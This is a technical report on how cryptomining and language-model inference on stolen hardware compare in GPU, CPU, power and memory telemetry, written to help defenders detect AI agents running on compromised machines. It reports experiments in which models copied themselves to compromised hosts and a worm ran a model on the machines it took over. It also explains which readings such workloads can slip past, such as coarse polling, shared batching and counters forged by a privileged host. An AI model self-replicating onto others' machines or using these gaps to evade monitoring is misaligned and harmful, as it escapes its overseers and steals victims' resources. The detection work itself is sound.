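# Cryptomining and language-model inference on stolen hardware: how their workload signatures compare

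## Mining, inference and the readings a defender can take

Cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's computer without permission, is the established covert use of stolen computing power. *Cryptominers’ Anatomy*, a study by the network and security company Akamai, traces the practice to 2013 and describes the typical miner of 2024 as noisy and indiscriminate in which machines it infects, much like those of ten years earlier. Cryptojacking appeals to criminals because it turns a break-in directly into money, with no ransom to negotiate and no stolen data to sell.

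Language models have recently become a second possible use for stolen machines, after cryptomining. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands and act on the results, and it needs computing power for every decision it makes. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built in a sealed virtual network, that runs a freely downloadable model on the machines it takes over. Palisade Research reported experiments in which models copied themselves to compromised hosts and started up there. An agent that runs on stolen hardware in this way, called an illicit agent here, doesn't need a commercial AI company, which could refuse its requests or close its account. Defenders are therefore largely limited to monitoring the hardware it occupies and the network it crosses. They already monitor hardware for miners.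 Whether the same monitoring would catch an illicit agent, and whether it would do so more or less easily, depends on how the two compare in workload signature, the pattern a program leaves in hardware and system readings over time.

### What the two workloads do

Mining is how some cryptocurrencies decide who adds the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. Under proof of work, a miner combines the block's data with an arbitrary number called a nonce and runs the result through a hash function, whose output nobody can predict without computing it. If the output falls below a target set by the network, the miner earns a reward. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. When each try succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of tries is 1/*p*. In Akamai's simplified example, a one-byte hash has a maximum value of 255 and the target is 31, so a miner needs about eight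 tries on average. Real networks make success far less likely on each try and keep adjusting the difficulty so that blocks arrive at a steady rate.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) calls mining memoryless, meaning that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to succeed. Mining therefore has no natural stopping point, and an hour of hashing at three in the morning is as likely to earn a reward as an hour at noon.

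The chip used for hashing depends on the coin. Akamai names Monero as the most notorious choice among cryptojackers, partly for its privacy and partly because its algorithm, RandomX, suits ordinary processors (CPUs). RandomX needs a lot of memory and uses many features of a modern CPU, so specialised mining chips have little advantage. Much cryptojacking may therefore leave no trace on a graphics processor (GPU). Other coins suit GPUs, and MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists a campaign that mined on GPUs.

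A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Nvidia makes nearly all the GPUs discussed here. Each contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and a program that runs on them is called a kernel. The GPU also has its own fast memory, called VRAM. The A100, a data-centre model, has 108 SMs and 40 or 80 gigabytes of VRAM.

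Inference means running a trained language model to produce output. The GPU reads the prompt (the prefill phase), then generates text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time (decode). It works through the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, again for each token, so the weights must sit in VRAM for inference to run quickly. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take 14 GB, and Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured 14.9 GB for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far, takes additional memory, which grows with the text.

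The model computes nothing between requests, but operators usually keep its weights loaded because loading them again takes time. In Vadari's test on an H100, the A100's successor, this took just under 30 seconds. An agent also pauses while it waits for each command to finish.

### Four kinds of theft

In the simplest case, an intruder breaks into a computer and runs their own program on it, so the whole workload signature appears on the victim's hardware, mixed with its normal activity. But an illicit agent doesn't have to run a model on every machine it controls. In the worm that Guan and colleagues tested, machines too weak to run the model sent their queries to compromised machines with GPUs. A miner that runs on ordinary CPUs can use every infected machine, including the weak ones, which gives the defender more places to find it.

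An intruder with a stolen cloud account can rent new GPU instances (virtual machines with a GPU attached) instead of using the victim's existing ones. The new instances have no normal workload to compare against, so their existence is better evidence than their activity. MITRE recommends watching for new instances in regions the customer does not use. It hardly matters whether such an instance is mining or running a model, since the customer authorised neither.

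A hijacked endpoint is a model service that its owner set up and an intruder uses. The intruder's requests increase the GPU's load, but the program, the model files and most of the occupied VRAM are the owner's. Hardware readings can show the increase in traffic but not whose traffic it is. Mining has no close equivalent, because an intruder who mines has to bring software that the victim never installed.

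When someone uses stolen keys to a commercial model, the work runs on the AI company's hardware and the victim receives the bill. MITRE classifies this practice, known as LLMjacking, under cloud service hijacking and suggests looking for requests from unauthorised regions or under unusual identities. Monitoring the victim's own GPUs cannot detect it, so it falls outside any comparison of workload signatures, even though it may be attractive to an illicit agent.

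### The readings one by one

Telemetry is the set of readings a machine provides about its own state. On Nvidia hardware, most of it comes through the NVML software library and nvidia-smi, a command that prints the library's readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings once a second to classify GPU workloads and found that this did not measurably slow the monitored programs.

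**GPU utilization** is the figure most people look at, and it is easy to misread. NVIDIA defines it as the "percent of time over the past sample period" in which "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. The definition does not account for how much of the chip the kernel used. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) ran an endless loop on an A100, varied the number of SMs it kept busy, and showed that a job on a single SM, less than 1% of the chip, can still register as 100% utilization.

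A finer reading, SM activity, corrects for this. NVIDIA's *Profiling* guide defines it as the share of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all the SMs. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a four-week record from 208 H100s, power draw correlated at 0.95 with a reading of this type and at 0.79 with the ordinary utilization figure. But an SM activity of 20% can mean that a fifth of the SMs worked throughout or that all of them worked a fifth of the time, so the value alone can't distinguish a small steady load from a large bursty one. Threads waiting for data from memory also count as active.

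**Memory occupancy** is the amount of VRAM that programs have reserved, whereas the counter that nvidia-smi labels "memory utilization" measures the share of time in which any program was reading or writing VRAM. A loaded model waiting for a request holds its 15 GB while the counter stays near zero, and a small program that reads and writes constantly can drive the counter up while reserving very little. An alarm on "memory utilization" is therefore unsuited to detecting an idle model.

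**Memory-bandwidth use** differs from memory utilization, which measures a share of time and can be as high under light traffic as under heavy traffic. NVIDIA's profiling counters better reflect the volume of traffic by recording the fraction of clock cycles in which data moved to or from VRAM. In practice that fraction peaks at about 80%, so a reading of 75% means memory is almost saturated.

**Power and clocks** are best read together. The driver reports the whole GPU board's power draw in watts and the SM and memory clock speeds in megahertz. Vadari measured what happens when a program opens an H100 without doing any work. Under the driver's default settings, the SM clock jumped from 345 to 1,980 MHz and stayed there, and power rose from 72 to 122 watts. Filling up to 64 GB of VRAM then changed the draw by less than one watt, and a real 7-billion-weight model idled at the same power as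 an empty block of memory of about the same size. The pattern held on all four GPU types tested, though Vadari tested only one card of each. A defender can therefore use an idle GPU's power and clock to tell that some program has it open, but not whether that program is holding a language model. A paused miner that kept the GPU open should produce the same rise in power and clock speed.

**Temperature** follows power with a delay, which smooths out short bursts. Some server modules, NVIDIA warns, provide no temperature reading.

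**PCIe traffic** is the data crossing the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Loading a model quickly sends many gigabytes across this link. In Vadari's H100 trace, the transfer into VRAM took about three of the thirty seconds. The basic NVML reading covers only the last 20 milliseconds, so a monitor that polls once a second measures traffic only 2% of the time, and one that polls once a minute could easily miss a model loading. The profiling counters avoid this gap by averaging over the whole interval.

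**CPU counters** matter because Monero is mined mainly on CPUs. Besides overall CPU load, a defender can read the processor's hardware counts of events such as completed instructions and failed look-ups in fast memory. Rahman and Tajdari cite 2019 work by Gangwal and colleagues, who used such counters to look for covert mining.

**Process lists** show which program is creating a load. On the GPU, nvidia-smi lists each process's ID, name, type and VRAM use, so 15 GB held by an unfamiliar program would stand out to anyone who knew the machine. The tool cannot report memory per process on Windows when the GPU uses the driver mode meant for graphics, and it gives no utilization figures for GPUs that an administrator has split into separate partitions.

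### Who can take the readings, and who can forge them

The owner of a machine can take all of these readings, though the profiling counters require administrator rights. Few owners record them all.

A cloud provider controls the physical host, the software that divides it among customers, the network and the billing records. An intruder who compromises a customer normally controls none of these. But Monfared and colleagues note that virtualization hides low-level telemetry and makes GPU use hard to attribute. Network records partly make up for this when the workload is mining. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) advises AWS customers to turn on alerts for machines that contact addresses with known cryptocurrency activity. These alerts would not catch a model running on the stolen machine itself, because it has no mining pool to contact.

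A power meter shows only the total draw of a machine or rack, not that of individual programs or chips, but the total is still useful as a check. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug on a desktop computer and compared its readings with the driver's power figures across 49 workloads, with timestamps that matched to within half a second.

An independent check matters because an intruder may control the source of every other reading. An intruder with an ordinary user account can give a miner an innocent name but cannot rewrite the driver's counters. Full control of the operating system removes that protection. Monfared and colleagues point out that even an H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Utilization, memory, clocks, temperature, board power, CPU counts and process lists all reach the defender through software that such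 an intruder can alter. Some miners already have this level of access. MITRE lists Skidmap, a miner that works as a rootkit inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their classifier works against someone who controls the whole machine only if the hardware guarantees that nobody can switch off the polling, change the values or feed in invented ones.

An intruder cannot edit the wall meter, the cloud bill or a network log kept on another device from within the compromised machine. These records may be most useful when compared with readings from inside the machine. If the driver reports that an H100 is idling at 72 watts while the server's meter shows several hundred watts more than the rest of the machine can account for, the mismatch is evidence of tampering, whatever the hidden program is.

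Mining is commonly assumed to be steady and compute-bound (limited by the speed of arithmetic), and inference to be bursty and memory-heavy, but neither assumption always holds. The first fits the lottery described above, and the second fits a model that waits in VRAM for its next request. However, RandomX is designed to use a lot of memory, and an agent with a long list of tasks may hardly pause. "Memory-heavy" can also mean either the VRAM a program holds or the bandwidth it uses, which a defender reads from different counters.

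## What theory predicts for each workload

A processor does arithmetic and moves data, and most programs run out of one of these abilities while the other still has capacity to spare. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave programmers a simple way to predict which will run out first. Their method uses the chip's peak arithmetic rate, its peak memory bandwidth, and the program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it moves between the chip and main memory. On a GPU, main memory means VRAM. The formula is:

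attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this gives a roof-shaped line that slopes up to a corner, called the ridge point, and then runs flat. Programs to the left of the ridge point are memory-bound, and those to the right are compute-bound.

The ridge point depends on the chip, so the same program can be compute-bound on one machine and memory-bound on another. One of the processors that Williams and colleagues examined could perform 17.6 billion operations a second and move 15 GB a second, which put its ridge just above one operation per byte. Its successor had about four times the arithmetic throughput and the same memory bandwidth, so its ridge was at 4.4. A program with an intensity of 2 would be compute-bound on the first chip and memory-bound on the second.

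Williams and colleagues intended the model to cover operations other than ordinary arithmetic, so it also suits hashing, which consists largely of shuffling bits. They count only traffic that gets past the chip's caches to main memory.

### The figures for one card

Every GPU example below uses the RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020. According to NVIDIA, it has 24 GB of VRAM, 936 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 82 SMs, 6 MB of shared cache and a power rating of 350 watts.

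Its peak arithmetic rate depends on the kind of number. Tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication, reach 71 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers with running totals kept at 32 bits, and 284 trillion on 8-bit integers. The ordinary integer units reach 17.8 trillion. Dividing each rate by the bandwidth gives ridge points of about 76 operations per byte for 16-bit matrix work, 303 for 8-bit matrix work and 19 for ordinary integer work. NVIDIA also lists doubled tensor rates, but only for matrices with half their entries set to zero in a fixed pattern.

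A memory-bound program running at its limit should use nearly all the available memory bandwidth and do little arithmetic, while a compute-bound program should do the reverse. GPU utilization can read 100% for both.

The roofline is an upper bound, and real programs fall short of it. It assumes that the chip always has enough other work to do while it waits for data from memory.

### Hashing with and without memory

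Bitcoin's SHA-256 fits the usual picture of mining. Ethereum's *EIP-1057*, which proposes a new mining algorithm and reviews the existing ones, describes SHA-256 as a sequence of additions, logical operations and rotations. Each GPU thread keeps the block data in its registers, the small stores beside the arithmetic units, and changes the nonce there. It performs thousands of operations per attempt and reads almost nothing from VRAM, so its arithmetic intensity is very high. A GPU mining Bitcoin should therefore show saturated integer units, idle tensor cores, almost no memory traffic and very little VRAM in use.

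SHA-256 mining is a poor use of a stolen GPU. The Ethereum proposal estimates that a specialised chip can be about 1,000 times as efficient as a GPU at SHA-256. A thief doesn't pay for electricity but still competes with those chips for rewards. The thief can earn more from a coin that other people mine on GPUs.

The designers of such coins deterred specialised chips by making memory the bottleneck, so mining these coins is not compute-bound. Ethash, the best-known example, was Ethereum's mining algorithm until September 2022, and Ethereum Classic still uses a slightly modified version, according to CoinCalculators' *Ethash Algorithm*. An Ethash miner stores a large table of pseudo-random data in VRAM. It hashes the block data and nonce, uses the result to choose a place in the table, reads 128 bytes there and mixes them into the result. The mixed value determines where to read next. After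 64 reads, the miner computes a final hash and compares it with the target.

The constants in the Ethereum Foundation's specification give 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KiB, per hash. The bandwidth of the RTX 3090 therefore sets a ceiling:

936,000,000,000 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 114 million hashes a second

Faster arithmetic wouldn't raise it. The mixing takes one multiplication and one logical operation for every four bytes, or half an operation per byte. The hashing at the start and end adds more, but the total stays well below the ridge at 19. The same Ethereum proposal says that a custom chip for Ethash could be little more than a memory interface and a small compute unit, and estimates that the chip's advantage over a GPU would be only about twofold.

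Each memory read in an Ethash hash has to wait for the one before it. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel* describes a version for programmable chips that works on a batch of hashes at once, so that the memory always has requests to serve. A GPU does the same with thousands of threads. The table that Ethash reads from starts at 1 GiB and grows by about 8 MiB per epoch (a fixed number of blocks), so it occupies about 5 GB after 500 epochs. An Ethash miner should therefore occupy several gigabytes of VRAM, saturate the memory bandwidth and leave most of the arithmetic units idle.

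ProgPoW, the proposed successor to Ethash, shows that an algorithm can load both a GPU's memory and its arithmetic units, though Ethereum gave up mining without adopting it. ProgPoW doubles each read to 256 bytes, which halves the hash-rate ceiling to 57 million hashes a second, and fills the time between reads with random arithmetic. Counting the steps in its main loop gives about five operations per byte, roughly ten times as many as in Ethash. The random sequence changes about every two minutes, and each time the miner has to generate and compile new code on the CPU, which would give a defender a small, regular trace outside the GPU.

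Equihash, the algorithm behind Zcash, also makes mining depend on memory. Miners must find matching patterns in a large set of hashes, which takes a lot of sorting. *Equihash* (2017) shows that memory bandwidth limits parallel versions of the algorithm. The paper's reference settings need 700 MB, and a miner with half that much memory has to do 1,000 times as much computation. The Ethereum proposal gives a working size of about 150 MB for Equihash, so a miner can be memory-bound without occupying much memory.

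### RandomX and the CPU

For each hash, a miner using Monero's RandomX generates eight random programs of 256 instructions and runs each one 2,048 times. According to the RandomX design notes, these programs should use the caches, the integer and floating-point units and the memory controller, among other parts of the CPU.

All RandomX threads share a 2,080 MiB dataset in ordinary RAM. Each thread also has a 2 MiB scratchpad, a working area small enough to stay in the L3 cache, the processor's largest and slowest cache. Another mode uses 256 MiB in place of the dataset, so a miner can run in far less memory but at a much lower hash rate.

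Every pass through a program reads 64 bytes from the dataset. Each hash makes about 16,384 of these reads, or 1 MiB in total, according to reaster.dev. One channel of DDR4, a common type of RAM, supports about 4,000 to 6,000 hashes a second, according to the RandomX documentation. That requires only 4 to 6 GB a second, while a channel of DDR4-3200 can move 25.6 GB a second, so bandwidth doesn't limit the miner. Because each read goes to an unpredictable place, the time it takes to return matters more than the volume of data. The L3 cache causes smaller delays. Its access time of 30 to 50 clock cycles can stall a program, according to the RandomX design notes.

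The roofline has no term for such delays, so it predicts saturated arithmetic or saturated memory bandwidth, and a RandomX miner should show neither. The clearest sign should be constant CPU load, because the operating system counts a core as busy while it waits for memory. Even so, the load may be lower than expected. A processor with 16 hardware threads and 16 MiB of L3 cache has room for only eight scratchpads, and a miner that runs eight threads for this reason will show about 50% CPU load at its best speed, too low to trigger an alarm set at 90%.

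In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues similarly described Bitcoin mining as processor-oriented and Monero mining as memory-oriented. Their description of Monero refers to its earlier algorithm, CryptoNight, which also used a 2 MB scratchpad.

### Mining with the arithmetic of AI

Miners on Pearl, a blockchain launched in 2026, multiply large matrices, which is also the main work of a language model. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein designed its protocol, cuPOW, in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) so that a single multiplication could both serve an AI customer and earn coins.

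The miner chooses two matrices, *A* and *B*, and has to compute (*A* + *E*)(*B* + *F*), where *E* and *F* are noise matrices that the protocol derives from a hash of *A*, *B* and a fresh random seed. Without the noise, a miner could choose matrices that are easy to multiply, or reuse an old answer. If the noise were completely random, recovering the useful product *AB* afterwards would take two more full multiplications, tripling the work.

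Komargodski and colleagues avoid this with low-rank noise. Each noise matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, whose narrow dimension *r* is much smaller than the full size *n*. Removing the noise then takes on the order of *n*²*r* operations, compared with *n*³ for the main multiplication. But a miner who sets *A* and *B* to zero only has to multiply *E* by *F*, which takes little computation because both are low-rank. To prevent this, the protocol bases the proof on both the noisy multiplication and the intermediate sums that build up as it proceeds block by block. A miner who skips the blocks doesn't have those sums. The designers conjecture that no shortcut gives a significant advantage, and they support this by linking it to another problem they believe to be hard.

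In Pearl's version, every matrix entry is a whole number from −64 to 64, which fits in one byte. The miner commits to its matrices with a hash, adds the noise, multiplies them, folds each tile of the result into another hash and compares that hash with the target. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) gives the production size as 131,072 rows in the first matrix (*M*) and 131,072 columns in the second (*N*). The shared inner dimension (*K*) was 4,096 in Basu's tests.

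These sizes determine the arithmetic intensity. The multiplication takes 2*MNK* operations, a multiplication and an addition for each term. Reading both inputs once takes (*M* + *N*)*K* bytes. Dividing the first by the second cancels *K*:

2*MN* ÷ (*M* + *N*) = 131,072 operations per byte

This is more than 400 times the card's ridge point for 8-bit matrix work. A real miner can't reach it, because with *K* at 4,096 the inputs take up 1.07 GB and the shared cache holds only 6 MB, so the GPU has to read the same data many times. If the SMs work together on a 1,024 by 1,024 patch of the result and share each piece of input through the cache, the intensity is 1,024. At the full 284 trillion operations a second, the miner would then use 277 GB a second, about 30% of the bandwidth, and would still be compute-bound. Basu's readings from live Pearl miners agree with this.

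The complete product would take 69 GB at four bytes per entry, far more than the card holds, so the miner has to hash each tile and discard it, which can keep VRAM use to a few gigabytes. One multiplication takes about half a second at the peak rate, and then the miner starts another.

A cuPOW miner uses the same tensor cores as a language model, so high tensor-core activity would rule out an ordinary hash miner but not a cuPOW miner. Pearl's verification checks that the miner did the arithmetic, not where the matrices came from, and its reference miner fills them with random numbers. Pearl's software can also combine mining with real inference, in which case one process would hold a language model and earn coins. Basu estimates that combining them would reduce the hash rate by 10–30%, which gives someone who only wants coins a reason to leave the model out.

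Pearl mining is also very unlikely to appear on a stolen machine without a GPU. Basu's miner processed 2.85 million tiles a second on an RTX 3090, more than 2,000 times the 1,283 it processed on an eight-core server CPU.

### Prefill and decode

A language model multiplies its weights by the numbers that represent each token. Each weight occupies two bytes at 16-bit precision and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. If the GPU processes *n* tokens together, it can read each weight once and use it *n* times, performing 2*n* operations for every two bytes read. The intensity is therefore about *n* operations per byte.

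During prefill, *n* is the length of the prompt. Any prompt longer than about 76 tokens should be compute-bound on the RTX 3090, and an agent's prompt is usually much longer because it contains instructions and the output of earlier commands. For a model with 8 billion weights, a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 32 trillion operations, or 0.45 seconds at the card's peak speed, while reading the weights once takes 0.017 seconds. Attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, adds work that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

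If the software keeps the KV cache from an agent's previous step, the GPU processes only the new text in the next one. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that prefill time rose almost linearly with the number of tokens not already in the cache.

Decode for a single user has *n* = 1. The GPU reads the entire model to produce one token, at about one operation per byte. The 8-billion-weight model occupies 16 GB, so bandwidth limits it to:

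936 ÷ 16 ≈ 58 tokens a second

At that speed, the tensor cores run at about 1.3% of their peak arithmetic throughput. GPU utilization would still read close to 100%, and SM activity could also be high. Memory-bandwidth use should be a better indicator of what the GPU is doing.

Wang and colleagues saw the same shift on an A100. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, intensity fell from about 95 operations per byte in prefill to about 8 in decode. The decode figure is above one because they ran several prompts together. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) links the two phases to power draw, which is high and brief in prefill and lower but longer in decode.

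### What fills the VRAM

On top of the weights, the KV cache stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in every layer:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

KV heads are the parallel parts of the attention mechanism that have their own keys and values. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, has 32 layers with eight KV heads each, and each head's keys and values are 128 numbers long. Storing them at 16 bits takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. A text of 8,192 tokens takes 1 GiB, and one of 32,768 takes 4 GiB. Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers and four KV heads per layer, needs less than half as much per token.

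The cache also slows decode, because the GPU has to read it along with the weights. At 32,768 tokens, the ceiling for Llama-3-8B falls from 58 to about 46 tokens a second.

VRAM use climbs as an agent's text grows and drops when the agent starts a new task, but only if the software allocates memory as it goes. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reserves most of the card's memory at startup and divides it among requests itself, so the VRAM use a defender sees from outside the program stays flat.

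Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, changes these figures. At 4 bits, an 8-billion-weight model takes about 4 GB and has a ceiling of 234 tokens a second. A 32-billion-weight model at 4 bits takes 16 GB and has a ceiling of 58 tokens a second, the same as the 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits. VRAM occupancy is therefore weak evidence of which model is running. It may not distinguish a model from a miner either, since the 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits takes less than the 5 GB that Ethash needs after 500 epochs.

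Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few of these for each token, so they read much less memory than they occupy. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion weights but uses 3.3 billion per token, choosing eight of 128 experts in each layer. At 4 bits it occupies about 15 GB and reads only about 1.65 GB per token. That puts its ceiling near 570 tokens a second, though a real system is unlikely to get close. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with substantial overhead from choosing and launching experts when few requests are running. A mixture-of-experts model with one user could therefore hold most of a card's VRAM while leaving much of its bandwidth unused.

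### Several requests at once

Serving software often processes several requests as a batch. The GPU then uses each weight it reads to process one token from every request, so the intensity of decode rises with the number of requests. Under the roofline model, decode would become compute-bound on the RTX 3090 at about 76 simultaneous requests.

The KV cache keeps most agent workloads from reaching 76 simultaneous requests. With 16 GB of weights loaded, about 8 GB remain, enough to cache roughly 61,000 tokens in Llama-3-8B. Divided among 76 requests, that is about 800 tokens each, which is very little for an agent. At 8,192 tokens each, only seven agents fit.

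Batching does not reduce the cache reads, because each request has its own text. In each step, the card must read 16 GB of weights and 7.5 GB of cache for the seven agents. It can complete about 40 such steps a second and produce about 280 tokens in total, nearly five times the single-user ceiling. Its tensor cores would still run at less than a tenth of their peak. Agents with long texts should remain memory-bound on a card of this size, however many share it.

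For a mixture-of-experts model, batching makes the GPU read more data because different tokens need different experts. If 16 tokens each chose eight of 128 experts at random, together they would use about 64% of the experts. Memory traffic would then be much higher than the low level predicted for one user.

### A machine without a GPU

An eight-core desktop with two channels of DDR4-3200 has a memory bandwidth of 51.2 GB a second. The 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits could produce at most about 13 tokens a second on it. Qwen3-30B-A3B reads less data per token, so it could reach 31 tokens a second if the machine had 15 GB of RAM free. Both are fast enough for an agent that works unattended.

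Prefill slows down more on a CPU. Eight cores at 4 GHz, each doing 32 operations per cycle, perform about one trillion operations a second, so the 2,000-token prompt that took 0.45 seconds on the GPU takes about 32 seconds. All the cores would be busy throughout, much as they would be during mining.

During decode, the model should use nearly all of the machine's memory bandwidth. By the figures above, RandomX would use at most a quarter of that bandwidth on the same desktop. This is the reverse of the usual expectation that mining loads a machine more heavily and obviously than inference does. Memory traffic should therefore distinguish the two workloads even if CPU load alone does not.

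### Why a miner runs without pause

A miner's expected earnings are the reward per hash multiplied by the hash rate and the time it runs, so halving its duty cycle halves the income. Gangwal and colleagues use this to argue that an intruder who limits mining to avoid detection loses profit. The incentives therefore favour constant load, but some intruders accept that loss. Gangwal and colleagues also note that certain miners stop while the victim is using the computer.

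The load an agent puts on the GPU depends on its task. In a typical step, the agent reads new text, writes a command and waits for the result. If it reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 with the 8-billion-weight model on the RTX 3090, prefill takes 0.45 seconds and decode takes 5.1. If the command then runs for ten seconds, the GPU is busy for 5.6 seconds out of 15.6, a duty cycle of 36%. A longer command, such as a network scan that runs for an hour, would bring the duty cycle close to zero. An agent with no task would have the same effect, though the model would still occupy VRAM.

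The GPU is idle less often when several agents share a model. If each agent uses the GPU 36% of the time and they work independently, the chance that none of n agents is using it is 0.64^n. The GPU is then idle about 11% of the time with five agents and about 1% with ten. Sharing also slows each reply, which reduces the idle time further. Illicit agents could plausibly share a model this way, since the worm that Guan and colleagues built already shares its GPU machines with weaker hosts.

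Bursty load therefore results from low demand, not from inference itself. A defender who looks for intermittent load may find a machine serving one agent but miss a machine serving twenty. A constant load could come from a miner or from a model handling many requests.

Within a busy period, each inference request still switches from heavy arithmetic to heavy memory traffic, which mining does not do. This switch could distinguish inference from both Ethash, which should stay at the memory limit, and cuPOW, which should stay at the arithmetic limit. But it happens within seconds or less, so a monitor that records one reading a minute will average it away. Some serving software also blurs the switch. Vellaisamy and colleagues describe systems that cut long prompts into pieces and process them alongside the decode work of other requests.

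The table below collects the predictions. GPU rows refer to the RTX 3090 and CPU rows to the eight-core desktop.

| Workload | Bottleneck | Memory held | Memory-bandwidth use | Arithmetic | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 mining, GPU | Integer units | Very little | Near zero | Near maximum; tensor cores idle | Constant |
| Ethash mining, GPU | VRAM bandwidth | About 5 GB after 500 epochs | Near maximum | Low | Constant |
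| cuPOW mining, GPU | Tensor cores | A few GB | About 30% in the example | Near maximum | Constant |
| RandomX mining, CPU | Cache and memory delays | 2.1 GB, plus 2 MiB per thread | A quarter or less | Moderate; mining cores read as busy | Constant |
| Prefill, 8 billion weights at 16 bits, GPU | Tensor cores | 16 GB plus KV cache | Low | Near maximum | About 0.45 s per 2,000 new tokens |
| Decode, same model, one user | VRAM bandwidth | 16 GB plus KV cache | Near maximum | About 1% | About 5 s per 300 tokens |
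| Decode, same model, seven agents with long texts | VRAM bandwidth | About 23.5 GB | Near maximum | Under 10% | Nearly constant if tasks keep coming |
| Decode, mixture of experts at 4 bits, one user, GPU | Bandwidth or software overhead | About 15 GB plus KV cache | Possibly well below maximum | Low | Short bursts |
| Decode, 8 billion weights at 4 bits, CPU | RAM bandwidth | About 4 GB plus KV cache | Near maximum | Low; cores read as busy | About 23 s per 300 tokens |
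| Loaded model with no request, GPU | None | Weights and any reserved cache | Near zero | Near zero | Lasts until the next request |

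## Measurements of language models and agents at work

Bench measurements confirm the switch between prefill and decode, and show how much the readings depend on the software that runs the model. Most of these studies aimed to cut energy bills or speed up replies, and they ran a known model on known hardware, usually with nothing else using the GPU. On a victim's machine, the readings would also include the owner's work.

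### The two phases in power and utilization

In *WattsOnAI*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Llama2-7B on an A800, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market, and took readings every 0.1 seconds. Power peaked nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode and fluctuated more. The GPU clock was also less steady in prefill, but it ran slower, probably because heavy tensor-core work pushes the card towards its power limit and the card then reduces its clock speed. A defender who took a high clock speed as a sign of heavy arithmetic would therefore mistake each phase for the other.

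The phases were easy to tell apart partly because the test program paused for 15 seconds between them. In normal use, decode begins as soon as prefill ends, so the step in power is harder to find.

On an A100, Wang and colleagues found higher SM utilization in prefill and higher memory throughput in decode. While running Llama-3-8B, the chip executed instructions in only 27% of cycles in prefill and 24% in decode, so this measure barely distinguishes the two phases. The causes of stalls differed much more. In the main matrix steps, busy arithmetic units caused about 37% of stalls in prefill but only 3–4% in decode, where waiting for memory caused up to 58% of stalls in one of those steps. Separate counters for tensor cores and memory traffic are therefore more useful for telling the phases apart than a general measure of activity.

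Vellaisamy and colleagues measured a larger power gap on an H200, a newer data-centre card. They gave Llama-3.1-8B four prompts of 2,048 tokens each. When the model produced one token per prompt, so prefill dominated, the card drew 559 watts and was active 97.9% of the time. When it produced 128 tokens per prompt, the figures fell to 273 watts and 56.9%. For a model with one billion weights, activity fell to 28.6% with the longer output.

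Those decode figures are far below the near-100% utilization that a memory-bound program should show. This is probably because Vellaisamy and colleagues ran the models in a mode where the CPU launches each small GPU program separately, leaving the GPU idle between launches. Dedicated serving software reduces this idle time. Prithula and Khan (2026), in *Workload Characterization of Midsize GPU LLM Inference Under High-Concurrency Batching*, recorded 95% utilization for a model of the same size on an A40, a mid-range data-centre card with 48 GB of VRAM. The same model can therefore make a GPU look half idle or fully busy, depending on how its operator runs it.

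The prefill and decode phases also appear on AMD hardware. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show a power trace of Llama-3.1-8B on an MI300X, with about one second of prefill followed by 2.2 seconds of decode and brief spikes above the card's rated limit throughout. They argue that no single average, median or peak can describe a workload's power. Workloads other than language models can also draw power in bursts. In the same trace, the scientific program LSMS stayed near idle power with occasional bursts because it used the GPU for only one step of its calculation.

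### What a one-second reading misses

A defender can see the prefill peak only if it lasts long enough. Wang and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model on one A100 took 1.24 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model on an H100 took 25 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt and produce the first token of the reply.

On the H100 and H200, the driver reports power as an average over one second, so polling faster doesn't necessarily reveal shorter changes. If a card spent a tenth of a second in prefill at 559 watts and the rest of that second in decode at 273, the reading would be about 302 watts, and a jump of 286 watts would appear as one of 29. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded 756 GPUs once a second for a month. They analysed only sustained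 behaviour because sampling at that rate can smooth out or miss shorter changes.

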